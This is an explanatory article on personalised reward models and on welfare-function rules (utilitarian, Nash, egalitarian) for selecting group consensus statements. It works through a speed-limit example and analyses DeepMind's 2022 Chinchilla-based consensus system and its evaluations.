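# Reward models that predict individual approval and rank group statements by social welfare

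## How individual scores become a group choice

Groups that want to act together often need a text that all their members can sign, such as a motion or a joint letter. Drafting one is slow, and people who disagree about a subject will usually disagree about the draft too. Since 2022, several research teams have built systems that write several possible texts, use machine learning to predict how much each member would agree with each one, and select one based on those predictions. The selection method comes from welfare economics, where people have long argued about how to get from the welfare of individuals to a judgement about the group. The selection rule matters because the same predictions can lead to a different text under a different rule.

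Take five neighbours and the question "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" The question is a real one, which Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, put to people in the United Kingdom; the neighbours are fictional. Four of them want slower traffic. The fifth drives for a living and does not. Each writes a few sentences of opinion, and a computer drafts three candidate statements, texts that might stand as the position of the whole group:

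- A: "The limit should be 20 mph on every road in town."
- B: "The limit should be 20 mph near schools and shops, and stay as it is on main roads."
- C: "The council should look again at speed limits where there have been accidents."

On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) through 4 (indifference) to 7 (strong agreement), each of the four would give A a 7 and B a 6. The driver would give A a 1 and B a 3. All five would be indifferent to C and give it a 4.

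A language model, trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, drafts the candidates from the question and the five opinions. A second program, called a reward model, takes a text and returns a number. It is trained on people's ratings so that its numbers match their judgements as closely as possible. An ordinary reward model gives each text a single number, regardless of who is reading. A personalised reward model also takes in information about one reader, such as the opinion that reader wrote, and predicts an approval score, which is how much that reader would agree with the text.

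The reward model first predicts each person's score for every candidate. A rule then combines each candidate's five scores into one, and the system selects the candidate with the highest combined score. Engineers call this reranking, or best-of-N selection, where N is the number of candidates. Bakker and colleagues used sixteen candidates, so a group of five required eighty predictions. Changing the rule doesn't require changing the language model or the reward model, so it is easy to try several rules on the same group.

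### Three rules

An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns individual scores or rankings into a group choice. Ordinary elections and a later system, the Habermas Machine, use rankings. A welfare function instead uses the scores themselves to compute one number for the group. Three welfare functions come up often.

The utilitarian rule selects the candidate with the highest mean score, which is also the one with the highest sum if the group size is fixed. The egalitarian rule, also called Rawlsian or maximin, selects the candidate whose least satisfied person has the highest score. The Nash rule selects the candidate with the highest product of scores, which must all be above zero. The results for the neighbours are as follows.

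| Candidate | Scores | Mean | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | **5.8** | 2401 | 1 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 3 | 5.4 | **3888** | 3 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 1024 | **4** |

Each rule picks a different statement because each weighs the four's losses against the driver's gain differently. From A to B, the four lose one point each and the driver gains two, so the mean falls. The product depends on proportional changes. The driver's score triples while each of the others shrinks by a seventh, and 3 × (6/7)⁴ is about 1.6, so the product rises by about 60%. From B to C, the four lose eight points in total and the driver gains one, so the mean falls again. The product also falls, since (4/3) × (2/3)⁴ is only about 0.26. The minimum rises because it depends only on the lowest score, and none of the four drops below the driver.

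### From the mean to the minimum

The three rules turn out to be points on one line. For scores u₁ to uₙ, Bakker and colleagues use the family

W_α(u) = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1.

The formula raises every score to the power 1−α, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/(1−α). The parameter α is the inequality aversion. At α = 0 both exponents are 1, so the result is the mean. At α = 1 the outer exponent would require division by zero, so the formula is replaced by its limit, the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of the scores. Taking a root doesn't change which product is largest, so α = 1 is the Nash rule. Above 1 the inner exponent is negative and low scores begin to dominate the average. For candidate B at α = 10, the driver's 3 contributes 512 times as much as a neighbour's 6. As α goes to infinity, the result approaches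 the lowest score.

*Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) credits the family to the economist Anthony Atkinson. Run over the three candidates, it gives these values:

| α | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 5.80 | 5.40 | 4 | A |
| 0.5 | 5.37 | 5.32 | 4 | A |
| 1 (Nash) | 4.74 | 5.22 | 4 | B |
| 2 | 3.18 | 5.00 | 4 | B |
| 5 | 1.49 | 4.24 | 4 | B |
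| 10 | 1.20 | 3.58 | 4 | C |
| ∞ (egalitarian) | 1 | 3 | 4 | C |

C stays at 4 throughout because its five scores are equal. To find where two statements tie, we set their sums of powers equal. A and B tie when 4 × 7^(1−α) + 1 = 4 × 6^(1−α) + 3^(1−α), which a numerical search puts at α ≈ 0.55. B and C tie when 4 × 6^(1−α) + 3^(1−α) = 5 × 4^(1−α), at α ≈ 6.2. B wins everywhere between those two values.

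That is a wide range. Under W_α, a small gain for a person at score y counts (x/y)^α times as much as the same gain for a person at score x. At candidate A the scores are 7 and 1, so at α = 0.55 a small gain for the driver counts about three times as much as one for a neighbour. At candidate B the scores are 6 and 3, and at α = 6.2 the ratio is over seventy. So someone can give the dissenter much more weight than a utilitarian does and still be far from the egalitarian's answer.

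### Why this family

Five numbers can be combined into one in endless ways, and the argument for this family is that a short list of requirements rules out the others. Bakker and colleagues appeal to "six desirable axioms" without going through them. The economist Hervé Moulin explains them one at a time in *Cardinal Welfarism*, a chapter of his book *Fair Division and Collective Welfare*.

Monotonicity requires the group's number to rise when one person comes to like a candidate more and nobody comes to like it less. Symmetry requires a 1 from the driver to count the same as a 1 from anyone else. Continuity requires that a tiny change in the scores cannot overturn a clear preference. The fourth requirement, independence of unconcerned agents, is the least obvious and excludes the most rules. If a neighbour gives two candidates the same score, the choice between them must not depend on whether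 that score is a 2 or a 6. A rule that subtracted the spread of the scores from their mean would violate this requirement, since everyone's score affects the spread. Moulin gives a practical reason for the axiom. Without it, one would have to settle exactly who belongs to the group before making any comparison, because people with no stake in the matter could change the result.

Together these four axioms require the welfare function to be a sum, Σ g(uᵢ), with the same increasing function g for everyone, or to rank candidates as such a sum would. The fifth axiom, independence of common scale, requires the ranking to stay the same when everyone's scores are multiplied by the same factor, for example from a scale of 1 to 7 to a scale of 10 to 70. Only power functions and the logarithm satisfy it. The last axiom, the Pigou–Dalton principle, requires that group welfare not fall when a transfer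 from a better-off person to a worse-off one narrows the gap and leaves the total unchanged. This rules out powers above 1. The sum of squares, for example, is higher for two people at 7 and 1 (50) than for the same two at 4 and 4 (32). The remaining functions are the family above, with 1−α as the power and α at zero or higher.

Moulin's version is a sum without the averaging and the outer exponent. These two steps don't affect which candidate wins, but they make the result easier to interpret. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) adds axioms that fix the units, including one that a population in which everyone scores 1 has welfare 1, and derives the power mean from them. B's welfare of 5.22 under the Nash rule is therefore a value on the neighbours' own scale.

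The utilitarian rule and the minimum, at the two ends of the family, do not fully satisfy the axioms. The utilitarian rule meets the Pigou–Dalton principle only in the weak sense that it doesn't penalize equality; *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) describes it as "blind" to transfers that preserve the mean. More seriously, the minimum violates monotonicity by treating (7, 7, 7, 7, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) as equally good. The standard fix is leximin, which compares the lowest scores first, then the second lowest if those tie, and so on. Leximin is the true limit of the family's rankings as α grows, though no single formula for a group score can represent it. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) still accepts the utilitarian rule and the minimum, because they satisfy most of the axioms and are limits of functions that satisfy them all.

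The axioms do not determine α. They also assume that a 3 from one person means the same as a 3 from another, which Bakker and colleagues say they assume "for simplicity". Whether reward model scores meet that assumption is a separate question. To choose among the rules, one has to look at their defenders' arguments, which are mostly about justice and were not made with choosing statements in mind.

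### The utilitarian rule

The best argument for the mean comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose someone must choose among A, B and C before learning which of the five neighbours he will be, with a one-in-five chance of being each. A rational chooser maximises expected utility, and his expected score for each option is its mean, which is 5.8 for A, 5.4 for B and 4 for C. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, holds that making a moral judgement instead of a selfish one means choosing in this way, because the equal chances give every person's interests the same weight.

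The usual objection to the mean is that it will sacrifice one person for the rest. The driver's score of 1 under A is a mild case. Moulin describes a harsher one, which he calls "the slavery of the talented." Two people each divide 20 hours between leisure and growing corn, and need the two goods in equal amounts. While they are equally productive, treating them alike gives each a utility of 10. Then one becomes twice as productive. The utilitarian solution has him work 13.3 hours while the other does no work, so his utility falls to 6.7 and the other's rises to 20. The Nash rule gives the more productive person 10 and the other 15, and the egalitarian rule gives each 12.

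A subtler objection, due to Amartya Sen, bears directly on the α family. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025), Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain it using another of Harsanyi's results. Suppose that individual and moral evaluations both obey the axioms of expected utility, and that whatever is better for everyone is better overall. Then the moral ranking must follow a sum of individual utilities. But utility in this theorem reflects attitudes to risk, and it need not increase linearly with well-being. If it is the square root of well-being, which is the α = 0.5 member of the family, the sum is higher for two people at 5 than for one at 10 and one at 0, although total well-being is the same. So someone who accepts the theorem in full can still reject the plain mean of approval scores, unless they also accept that a point of approval is worth the same everywhere on the scale.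 Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this extra premise can be defended, though they grant that it looks implausible at first, because it would make a double-or-nothing gamble with one's whole well-being exactly as good as keeping what one has.

### The egalitarian rule

John Rawls also put his choosers behind a veil of ignorance, but did not let them assume an equal chance of being in each position. In Harsanyi's account of the argument, people who have no evidence about where they will end up should not assign probabilities, and should pick the arrangement whose worst position is best. Rawls also objected on moral grounds that passing over one person's interests because others would gain more treats that person as a means to the others' ends, and the driver could make the same objection to statement A.

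Harsanyi replies that the rule gives the worst-off person absolute priority, however little he gains and however much everyone else loses. In his example, a doctor has one dose of antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. The egalitarian rule gives the dose to the patient with cancer, for the sake of a few more months of life. In the neighbours' case, the rule likewise ranks C above B because C moves the driver from mild dislike to indifference, and it would still do so if there were four thousand people on the other side instead of four. Harsanyi also argues that the rule does not avoid probabilities, because a person who follows it behaves as if he were certain of ending up in the worst place.

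Rawls anticipated this sort of example, writing that every theory is presumably wrong somewhere and that what counts is which one does best overall. Harsanyi answered that an example aimed at a theory's central principle cannot be set aside as a detail. Harsanyi's reply seems stronger here, because Rawls was defending a principle for the basic institutions of a society, which are very different from a lukewarm sentence about speed limits. But this does not show that the mean is the right rule. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, yet concludes that the plain sum is only one of many functions that morality might tell us to maximise.

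### The Nash rule

The product comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, and its main attraction is that it requires less comparison between people. Suppose the driver expresses himself more emphatically, so that all his scores triple. The sums become 31 for A, 33 for B and 28 for C, so the utilitarian choice switches from A to B. The lowest scores become 3, 6 and 4, so the egalitarian choice switches from C to B. All three products triple, so the Nash choice does not change. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) notes that people usually want this kind of invariance because they believe one person's utility cannot be measured against another's. Game theorists still address this concern. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026), rescaling one player's payoffs changes the measured welfare loss from selfish play if welfare is a sum,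 but not if it is a product.

Moulin adds that the Nash rule, which maximizes the product of utilities, tends to produce sensible compromises. Ten people share a room with one radio. Six like the first of five stations, and each of the other four stations has a single fan. A utilitarian manager plays the first station all day. An egalitarian plays each for a fifth of the day, even though more people like the first. The Nash rule gives the first station six tenths of the day and the others one tenth each. This appealing property carries over only partly to statements. Reranking picks one text rather than dividing time among several, so a compromise can win only if the language model has written one.

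The product's weakness is that it depends on where zero is, and a rating scale has no natural zero. Multiplying one person's scores by a positive constant doesn't affect which statement wins, but adding a constant can change the result. If the neighbours' scale ran from 4 to 10 instead of 1 to 7, every score would rise by three without anyone changing their mind. The product would then be 10⁴ × 4 = 40,000 for A and 9⁴ × 6 = 39,366 for B, so the Nash rule would select A instead of B. Moulin finds the same problem in placing a public facility along a road, where two reasonable choices of zero lead to different sites. In bargaining, zero is what each party gets if the talks fail. For a statement, one would have to decide what counts as failure, perhaps having no statement at all, and how each person would rate that.

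Adding a constant to all of one person's scores doesn't change the utilitarian choice, because every candidate's sum moves by the same amount. Rescaling everyone's scores in the same way doesn't change the egalitarian choice, as long as the order of the scores is preserved, so it would not matter if the step from 6 to 7 were really larger than the step from 3 to 4. Moulin shows that, given some of the other axioms, each of these properties belongs to only one rule. Choosing a rule therefore partly means deciding which features of the scores to trust.

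The choice of rule also depends on what the scores are about. Moulin would use the utilitarian rule to site a swimming pool, because people who live far out have chosen to, and the egalitarian rule to site a post office or a police station, because everybody needs one. The same distinction applies to statements. There seems little reason for one driver's indifference to outweigh four people's enthusiasm if the neighbours only want to tell the newspaper what the street thinks, but his score of 1 deserves much more attention if the statement will bind him.

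## DeepMind's 2022 consensus system

The neighbours' scores were given, but a working system has to predict scores, and to learn how, it needs real people's ratings of real statements. Bakker and colleagues collected such ratings at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, and used them to train a generator that writes candidate statements and a personalised reward model that scores them. Both models started out as Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which DeepMind had announced in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Chinchilla had not been trained to follow instructions, so users had to prompt it with text that a statement would naturally continue. The prompted models in the experiments were all Chinchilla or a smaller relative, so wins over them are weak evidence of how the system would compare with the chatbots of 2026.

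### Questions, groups and ratings

The team wrote 152 questions by hand, including whether to ban short-haul flights within the UK and whether to cut the BBC's subsidy. They showed Chinchilla ten of these at a time and had it continue the list until they had 3,500 new questions, then read every one and kept 2,922. Most of their reasons for rejecting a question were practical, such as technical jargon, a false presupposition or a scope too narrow to argue about. They also removed questions that they thought might provoke extremist views or discriminatory attitudes, especially where the discussion could affect people differently by age, race, religion or sex. This limits what the results can show, because the remaining questions covered subjects like tobacco, prisons and plastic bags, on which people disagree but can usually tolerate hearing the other side.

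A clustering algorithm then sorted the questions into 125 topics. The team excluded 14 topics, containing 302 questions, from training so that they could test the system on unfamiliar subjects.

The team recruited participants online in the UK and put them in groups of four or five, which each took four questions in a row. For each question, participants had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words, with pasting disabled to discourage copying. After waiting up to two minutes while the models ran, they rated every candidate statement on two seven-point scales, one for agreement (from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") and one for quality (from "terrible" to "excellent"). They then rated the same candidates a second time in a new order. Participants also rated their agreement with the bare position, which is the question turned into an assertion, such as "We should lower the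 speed limit on roads," so that the team could determine each participant's side independently of the models' statements.

The team used the repeat ratings to check each participant's consistency. They computed Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for someone who repeats every rating exactly and 0 for someone whose ratings match only as often as chance would predict. They dropped everyone below 0.6, about a third of the participants, which left 1,028 of 1,524 in the training data and 1,164 of 1,687 in the evaluation data. This is a sensible guard against people who click at random, but it may also have removed some who were undecided, the people a consensus statement is most likely to sway.

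### How the ratings trained the two models

The team used the quality ratings to train the generator. They first prompted Chinchilla with the question and the opinions, presented as the record of a citizens' jury, a panel of ordinary people who deliberate on a public issue. The prompt ended where the jury's consensus view should begin, and Chinchilla wrote the rest. The team then fine-tuned Chinchilla, continuing its training on only the statements that raters thought well written. The main text of the paper gives the threshold as a mean quality rating of 6, but the appendix gives 5 for the training examples and 6 only for the examples used to decide when to stop training. The appendix is the better guide because it also lists the five thresholds the team tried and reports that 5 worked best. Two rounds of this process, the second using statements from the model produced by the first, yielded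 3,880 training examples.

To train the reward model, the team converted the agreement ratings into comparisons, each recording which of two candidates a person had rated higher on the same question. The main text mentions only dropping ties, but the appendix, again more detailed, adds that the team also dropped pairs one point apart, because the stricter filter made training faster and predictions better, even on test pairs that included one-point differences. Someone who rated four candidates 7, 6, 4 and 2 would thus supply five pairs, all except the 7 with the 6. The first round of data collection produced 6,639 pairs and the second 3,795, and the team trained the final reward model on all 10,434.

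The model takes in a question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and returns a number r. For each training pair it does this twice, once for the candidate that the person preferred and once for the other. The difference between the two results gives the probability that the model assigns to the person's actual choice:

P = σ(r_preferred − r_other), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, −log P, averaged over the pairs. If the model gives the preferred candidate a 2 and the other a 1, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it reverses the scores, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training raises the preferred candidate's score and lowers the other's. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so they have no fixed zero.

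The reward model is Chinchilla with one extra layer that converts its internal representation of the text into a single number. The team trained only the last 25 layers and stopped before completing one pass through the pairs, because each candidate appears in many pairs and the model began to memorise with further training. On new data it predicted people's choices better than six crude methods, including always choosing the longer candidate and choosing the one sharing the most words with the person's opinion. The second round of data improved its accuracy by only about one per cent, and collecting data was expensive, so the team stopped there.

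### Why the reward model reads one opinion

The generator reads the whole group's opinions because it has to write a statement that all of them might accept. The reward model reads only one person's opinion at a time, because the welfare function needs a separate score for each person. A model that read five opinions and returned one score for the group would already have traded some members' approval off against others', by a rule that nobody had chosen and that could be changed only by retraining the model. The one-person design also fits the data, since each rating came from one person who was shown the question, their own opinion and the candidate statement, the same three inputs the reward model takes. The group can be any size because the system runs the reward model once for each member.

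With this design, the model cannot represent how people react to one another. Someone might accept a weak compromise more readily after reading how strongly the others feel, but the model predicts that person's approval without using the others' paragraphs.

For each of the sixteen candidates, the generator received the group's opinions in a different random order, which made the candidates more varied and kept anyone from benefiting by being listed first. The main version of the system then reranked the candidates by mean score. Bakker and colleagues call this version SFT-Utilitarian (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning) and compare it with SFT-Base, the same fine-tuned generator without the reranking.

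### What the groups preferred

In the evaluations, a group rated statements from several versions of the system on the same question. One version beat another if the group's mean agreement with its statement was higher, and ties didn't count. The reranked version beat prompted Chinchilla in more than 70% of comparisons. In a separate experiment with 224 participants, it won 82.0% of comparisons against a zero-shot prompt, which contains only the instructions and the group's opinions, and 79.9% against a few-shot prompt, which adds three worked examples from other groups.

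That experiment also included a model with 1.4 billion parameters, a fiftieth the size of the large one. With fine-tuning and reranking, the small model beat the few-shot version of the large model 75.2% of the time and lost to the large model's reranked version only 59.4% of the time. So training on ratings mattered more than size, although the small model was trained on statements the large one had generated.

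Bakker and colleagues also had groups rate opinions that people had written. The reranked statements won about 65% of comparisons with the best human opinion. This is an easier test than it may seem, because the people writing opinions were stating their own views and had no reason to look for wording that the other four group members would endorse. A fair comparison would be with a person who had read all the opinions and tried to write a statement the whole group could accept.

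The system sometimes produced a statement that mostly copied one participant's opinion. The appendix gives an example about subsidising house prices, which the team picked at random from the divisive questions, meaning those on which at least one member of the group took the opposite side from the others. The first of the reranked statement's five sentences says that "we" support subsidies. The other four repeat one participant's opinion almost word for word, including a sentence that begins with "I". Another member of the group had opposed any subsidy, and the statement does not address that view.

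### Separating reranking from fine-tuning

A win of 80% over a prompted model combines two improvements. To pull them apart one has to compare the prompted versions with SFT-Base, and SFT-Base with the reranked version. The appendix gives the figures for divisive questions, which made up about half of those in the main evaluation:

| Version | Statement less divisive than the bare position | Unanimous consent |
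|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 54.6% | 33.8% |
| Few-shot prompt | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuned (SFT-Base) | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuned and reranked | 65.6% | 40.8% |

A statement has unanimous consent if every group member at least somewhat agrees with it. On this measure, the fine-tuned model did no better than a plain prompt, and the whole gain of about nine points came with reranking. This is likely because the fine-tuning examples were chosen for their high average quality ratings, which a well-written statement could easily get even if one member firmly disagreed with it. Only the reward model had learned to predict which people would agree with which statements.

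The team's headline figure is 41%, but a single statement from a prompted model already satisfied everyone about a third of the time on questions where participants had not all started on the same side. The margins of error are about five points either way.

Fine-tuning and reranking both improved ratings in general. The team fitted a regression that predicts each individual rating from the version that wrote the statement, adjusting for how generous each participant was and how easy each question was. On familiar topics, reranking had a coefficient of β = 0.12 (p = 0.011) in log-odds, which means it raised the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 13%, a small effect. On the 14 topics held out of training, the coefficient for reranking was 0.26, or about 30% higher odds, and the coefficient for moving from few-shot prompting to fine-tuning was 0.35, or about 42% higher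 odds. It is encouraging that reranking did no worse on unfamiliar topics, but it isn't obvious why it would do better. Those questions were less divisive (37.1% had a dissenter, against 50.6%), and perhaps a statement that suits everybody is easier to find when people mostly agree.

None of the experiments reranked the output of a prompted model, so it is unknown how far reranking could go without fine-tuning. Nor did any experiment rerank with an ordinary reward model that has no information about the reader. Picking the best of sixteen drafts by almost any reasonable standard should beat taking a single draft, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with using each person's opinion. There is also little evidence that the particular welfare function produced the gain. In a separate test of the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules, none picked statements that reliably did better by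 its own measure than the other rules' choices.

The best evidence that the opinions matter comes from a test that left some of them out. The team generated statements from the opinions of only some of a group's members, without telling anyone, and had the whole group rate them. Members whose opinions were used rated the statements 0.47 points higher on average than members whose opinions were left out, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7, according to Bakker's slides on the work. If the system had produced bland texts that suit any group, the two sets of ratings would have been the same. However, half a point is a small difference on a seven-point scale, so most of a statement's appeal did not depend on whether it drew on the rater's own opinion. The test also doesn't show which component was responsible, because the generator and the reward model both use the opinions.

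### The smoking ban

Bakker and colleagues print one group's opinions and ratings in full for the question "Should smoking be banned in the home?" Participant 1 thought a ban would be impossible to police and preferred to keep discouraging smoking, especially near children. Participant 2 thought the home is none of the government's business. Participant 4 agreed that the home is private but would ban smoking around children. Only participant 3 wanted smoking banned at home and everywhere else, because it puts pressure on the health services.

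The reranked system's statement would ban smoking in public places and allow it in the home, as a private space where people make their own decisions. Here is how the four rated it, and how they rated the statements from the other versions, on the scale from 1 to 7:

| Version | Position of the statement | Participants 1, 2, 3, 4 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and reranked | No ban at home, ban in public places | 5, 7, 3, 7 | 5.5 | 3 |
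| Fine-tuned | Ban at home if there are children | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Few-shot prompt | Ban at home | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Zero-shot prompt | No ban, though smoking is a bad habit | 3, 3, 5, 3 | 3.5 | 3 |

The statement included very little of what participant 3 wanted. It kept the ban in public places they had asked for, but participant 2 had already written that this would be fine, so the majority conceded nothing. It omitted the argument about the health services and, on the question itself, adopted the other three participants' position without qualification. Participant 3 somewhat disagreed with the statement.

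On these ratings, the other welfare rules would have made the same choice as the utilitarian rule, even though a rule that maximises the mean can disregard one person in four. Sorted from lowest to highest, the reranked statement's ratings are 3, 5, 7, 7, against 3, 3, 3, 5 for the zero-shot statement, 2, 4, 4, 6 for the fine-tuned one and 2, 3, 3, 6 for the few-shot one. It equals or beats every rival at every place, so any rule that treats people alike and counts higher ratings as better must rank it at least as high, whatever the inequality aversion α. A rule that considers only the lowest rating ties it with the zero-shot statement, and leximin breaks the tie in its favour. Participant 3 needed a better candidate, perhaps one that left the home alone and committed the group to paying for help with quitting. The system could select such a text only if the generator had written it, and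 the appendix doesn't print the fifteen candidates that lost.

Some of the ratings are also hard to reconcile with the opinions. Participant 2, who had written that the government has no place in the home, agreed with a ban there if children are present. Participant 3 somewhat agreed with a statement that rejected the ban they wanted, while the three people who opposed a ban somewhat disagreed with the statement. The participants may have disliked the wording or changed their minds after reading an argument. A model given only the four opinions could hardly have predicted these ratings.

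### What else a reward model can know about a person

A one-paragraph opinion on a single question gives little information about a person, and later personalised reward models mostly represent users in other ways. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a personalised reward as any function r(x, y, u) of a prompt x, a response y and a user u, without specifying how the user is represented. In the 2022 system, x is the question, y is the candidate statement and u is the person's written opinion.

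The most common substitute is a record of the person's past choices between pairs of chatbot replies. A handful of choices is far too little to train a model for one person from scratch, so the usual method, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes, is to learn a few reward components from everybody's data and then estimate only how much weight each person gives them. If one component rewards brevity and another caution, the model needs only two weights to describe each user. This works only if the weights vary across users in enough directions to reveal the components that matter, a condition that *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies mathematically. If everyone who liked short replies also liked cautious ones, no amount of their data would be enough to separate the two components.

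Other systems turn the record of a user's choices into a written description. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to suggest possible reasons why a user preferred one reply to another. The method keeps the reasons that help the model predict the user's other choices and condenses them into a short persona. The persona and the most informative of the user's past choices then go into the prompt of a model that acts as judge. They tested this on PRISM, a collection of chats on values and controversial subjects by people from many countries. With no information about the user, a judge with 70 billion parameters predicted 54.4% of choices correctly, where chance is 50%. It predicted 53.9% with the user's demographic details, 57.0% with a persona and past choices, and 57.8% with past choices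 alone.

These figures are low partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only the pairs on which automatic judges disagreed, but their order is still informative. A few of a person's own choices helped the large judge, while demographic details did not, though they helped a much smaller judge by about three points. This favours the general approach of Bakker and colleagues, who also asked people for their own input rather than inferring their views from demographics.

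*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a system from Alibaba, adds information about other people. It starts from a user's preferred and rejected replies and any criteria the user has stated. From these, the model writes a persona and a weighted scoring rubric to fit the situation, because the same person may want brevity while driving and a fuller answer at home. It writes several rubrics for the user and averages the resulting scores. It then finds users with similar preferences, scores the reply as they would, and adds the average of those scores. Zhang and colleagues report that the extra scoring raises accuracy by about 3%. Its most natural use is for new users with little history.

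This borrowing seems harmless in a chatbot, but in a group decision it would make a person's approval score depend partly on what strangers like. This would most hurt members with an unusual combination of views. For example, such a model would treat a driver who wants lower speed limits as a typical driver.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system that interviews each user, because people often don't know their own preferences about cases they have never considered. A language model guides the user's reflection, and the system builds the individual reward function from the dialogue. Some evidence suggests that a fuller statement of opinion would also help a consensus system. In an experiment in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), 42 people who had written about abortion rated five statements each.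 A prompted language model estimated how likely each statement was, given the person's opinion, and these estimates tracked the ratings better the more of the opinion the prompt contained.

For group statements, written opinions are more practical than a record of past choices. Five strangers who meet once to settle a speed limit have no such record, and their preferences among chatbot replies would reveal little about their views on road policy. They can each write a paragraph, then read it over and correct it, which nobody can do with a list of weights. DeepMind's later system, the Habermas Machine, also uses written opinions. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), its reward model still uses each member's opinion to predict how much that member would agree with a candidate statement, but it was trained on rankings, and the system converts its predictions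 into rankings before combining them.

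## The test of three welfare functions, and why it found no difference

Switching the 2022 system from the utilitarian rule to the Nash or egalitarian rule is easy but may not change much. In an experiment reported in an appendix, Bakker and colleagues had people rate statements selected under each of the three rules and found no reliable difference in the ratings.

### Nine comparisons

The main system produced statements for each group under each rule, and the group's members rated how far they agreed with them. The team calculated the mean, product and lowest score of each statement's ratings. If the rules work as intended, each rule's statement should score highest on the measure that rule uses. The statement with the highest predicted mean should also have the highest actual mean, and the statement picked to protect the least satisfied member should leave that member more satisfied than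 the other two statements do.

The team compared three pairs of rules on three measures, making nine comparisons. For each, they computed a win rate, the share of cases in which one rule's statement scored higher than the other's, excluding ties. In eight of the nine, the 95% confidence interval included 50%, the win rate expected by chance. In the ninth, the utilitarian rule's statements beat the egalitarian rule's on the egalitarian measure, the opposite of what would be expected.

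This exception is only weak evidence that the mean protects dissenters better than the minimum does. Even if the rules did not differ at all, nine independent comparisons would produce at least one such exception 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹). The true figure is probably lower, because these nine comparisons all drew on the same ratings and so were not independent.

The paper doesn't report how many people took part in this test, but it was at most 291, because 1,687 people took part in evaluations overall and the other experiments account for 1,396 of them. If 291 people were split into groups of four or five and each group answered four questions, they would complete between 230 and 290 rounds, before ties and unreliable raters are removed. With 250 usable comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate would be about six points, and the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage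 only if the true win rate were about 59% or higher.

That is roughly the effect of reranking itself, which Bakker and colleagues describe as similar to a 59.4% win rate over the same generator without reranking. So the test could reliably detect a difference between two rules only if switching rules had about as much effect as adding reranking. It would probably have missed an advantage of two or three percentage points. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with the same reliability would take nearly 800 comparisons without ties.

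The team is rightly cautious, writing that they cannot conclude from these results alone that different welfare functions lead to different behaviour. The results don't establish that the functions lead to the same behaviour either. The reasons for the null result matter because a better system would remove only some of them.

### A mean that already helps the dissenter

Bakker and colleagues attribute the lack of difference to a "prioritarian" effect of the utilitarian rule, meaning that it also helped the members who would otherwise have been least satisfied. In the main evaluations, the reranked statements beat every baseline on the group's lowest rating as well as on its mean, although the system optimized only the mean. If the statement with the best mean usually has a good minimum too, a rule that maximizes the mean and one that maximizes the minimum will select statements that do about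 equally well.

This effect can be strong even when people's tastes are unrelated. Suppose that five people's scores for sixteen candidates are all independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation s. The utilitarian rule, which chooses the candidate with the highest mean, gives an expected mean 0.79s above that of a random candidate. It raises the expected lowest score by the same amount, because with normal draws the gap between a candidate's mean and its lowest score is independent of the mean. The egalitarian rule, which chooses the candidate whose lowest score is highest, would raise the expected lowest score by 1.10s. The utilitarian rule therefore achieves about 70% of the egalitarian rule's improvement in the lowest score.

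The Nash rule is even harder to distinguish from the utilitarian one. When scores don't differ much, the geometric mean is approximately the ordinary mean minus the variance divided by twice the mean. If two candidates both have a mean of 5, a one-point difference in variance changes their geometric means by only about a tenth of a point. The Nash product therefore adds little information to the mean unless the group is badly split.

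So the team's explanation seems right but incomplete. It would not apply to the five neighbours and their speed limit, where the candidate with the best mean had the worst minimum because the driver wanted the opposite of the others. A full explanation would also have to cover why the experiment contained so few cases like theirs, or why the system failed to exploit them.

### Questions without a dissenter

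The test may have found no difference partly because the groups often agreed. Only about half the questions in the main evaluation were divisive. The appendix gives no such figure for the welfare test, but if its questions were similar, everyone in a group started on the same side about half the time, and the three functions would then have ranked the statements similarly.

Agreement of this kind shrinks the measured difference between the welfare functions but doesn't remove it. If half the questions were divisive, and the egalitarian rule won 60% of comparisons on those and 50% on the rest, its overall win rate would be about 55%. A test of this size would miss that more than half the time. Analysing only the divisive questions could reveal the difference, but would have halved a small sample. The appendix reports no such analysis.

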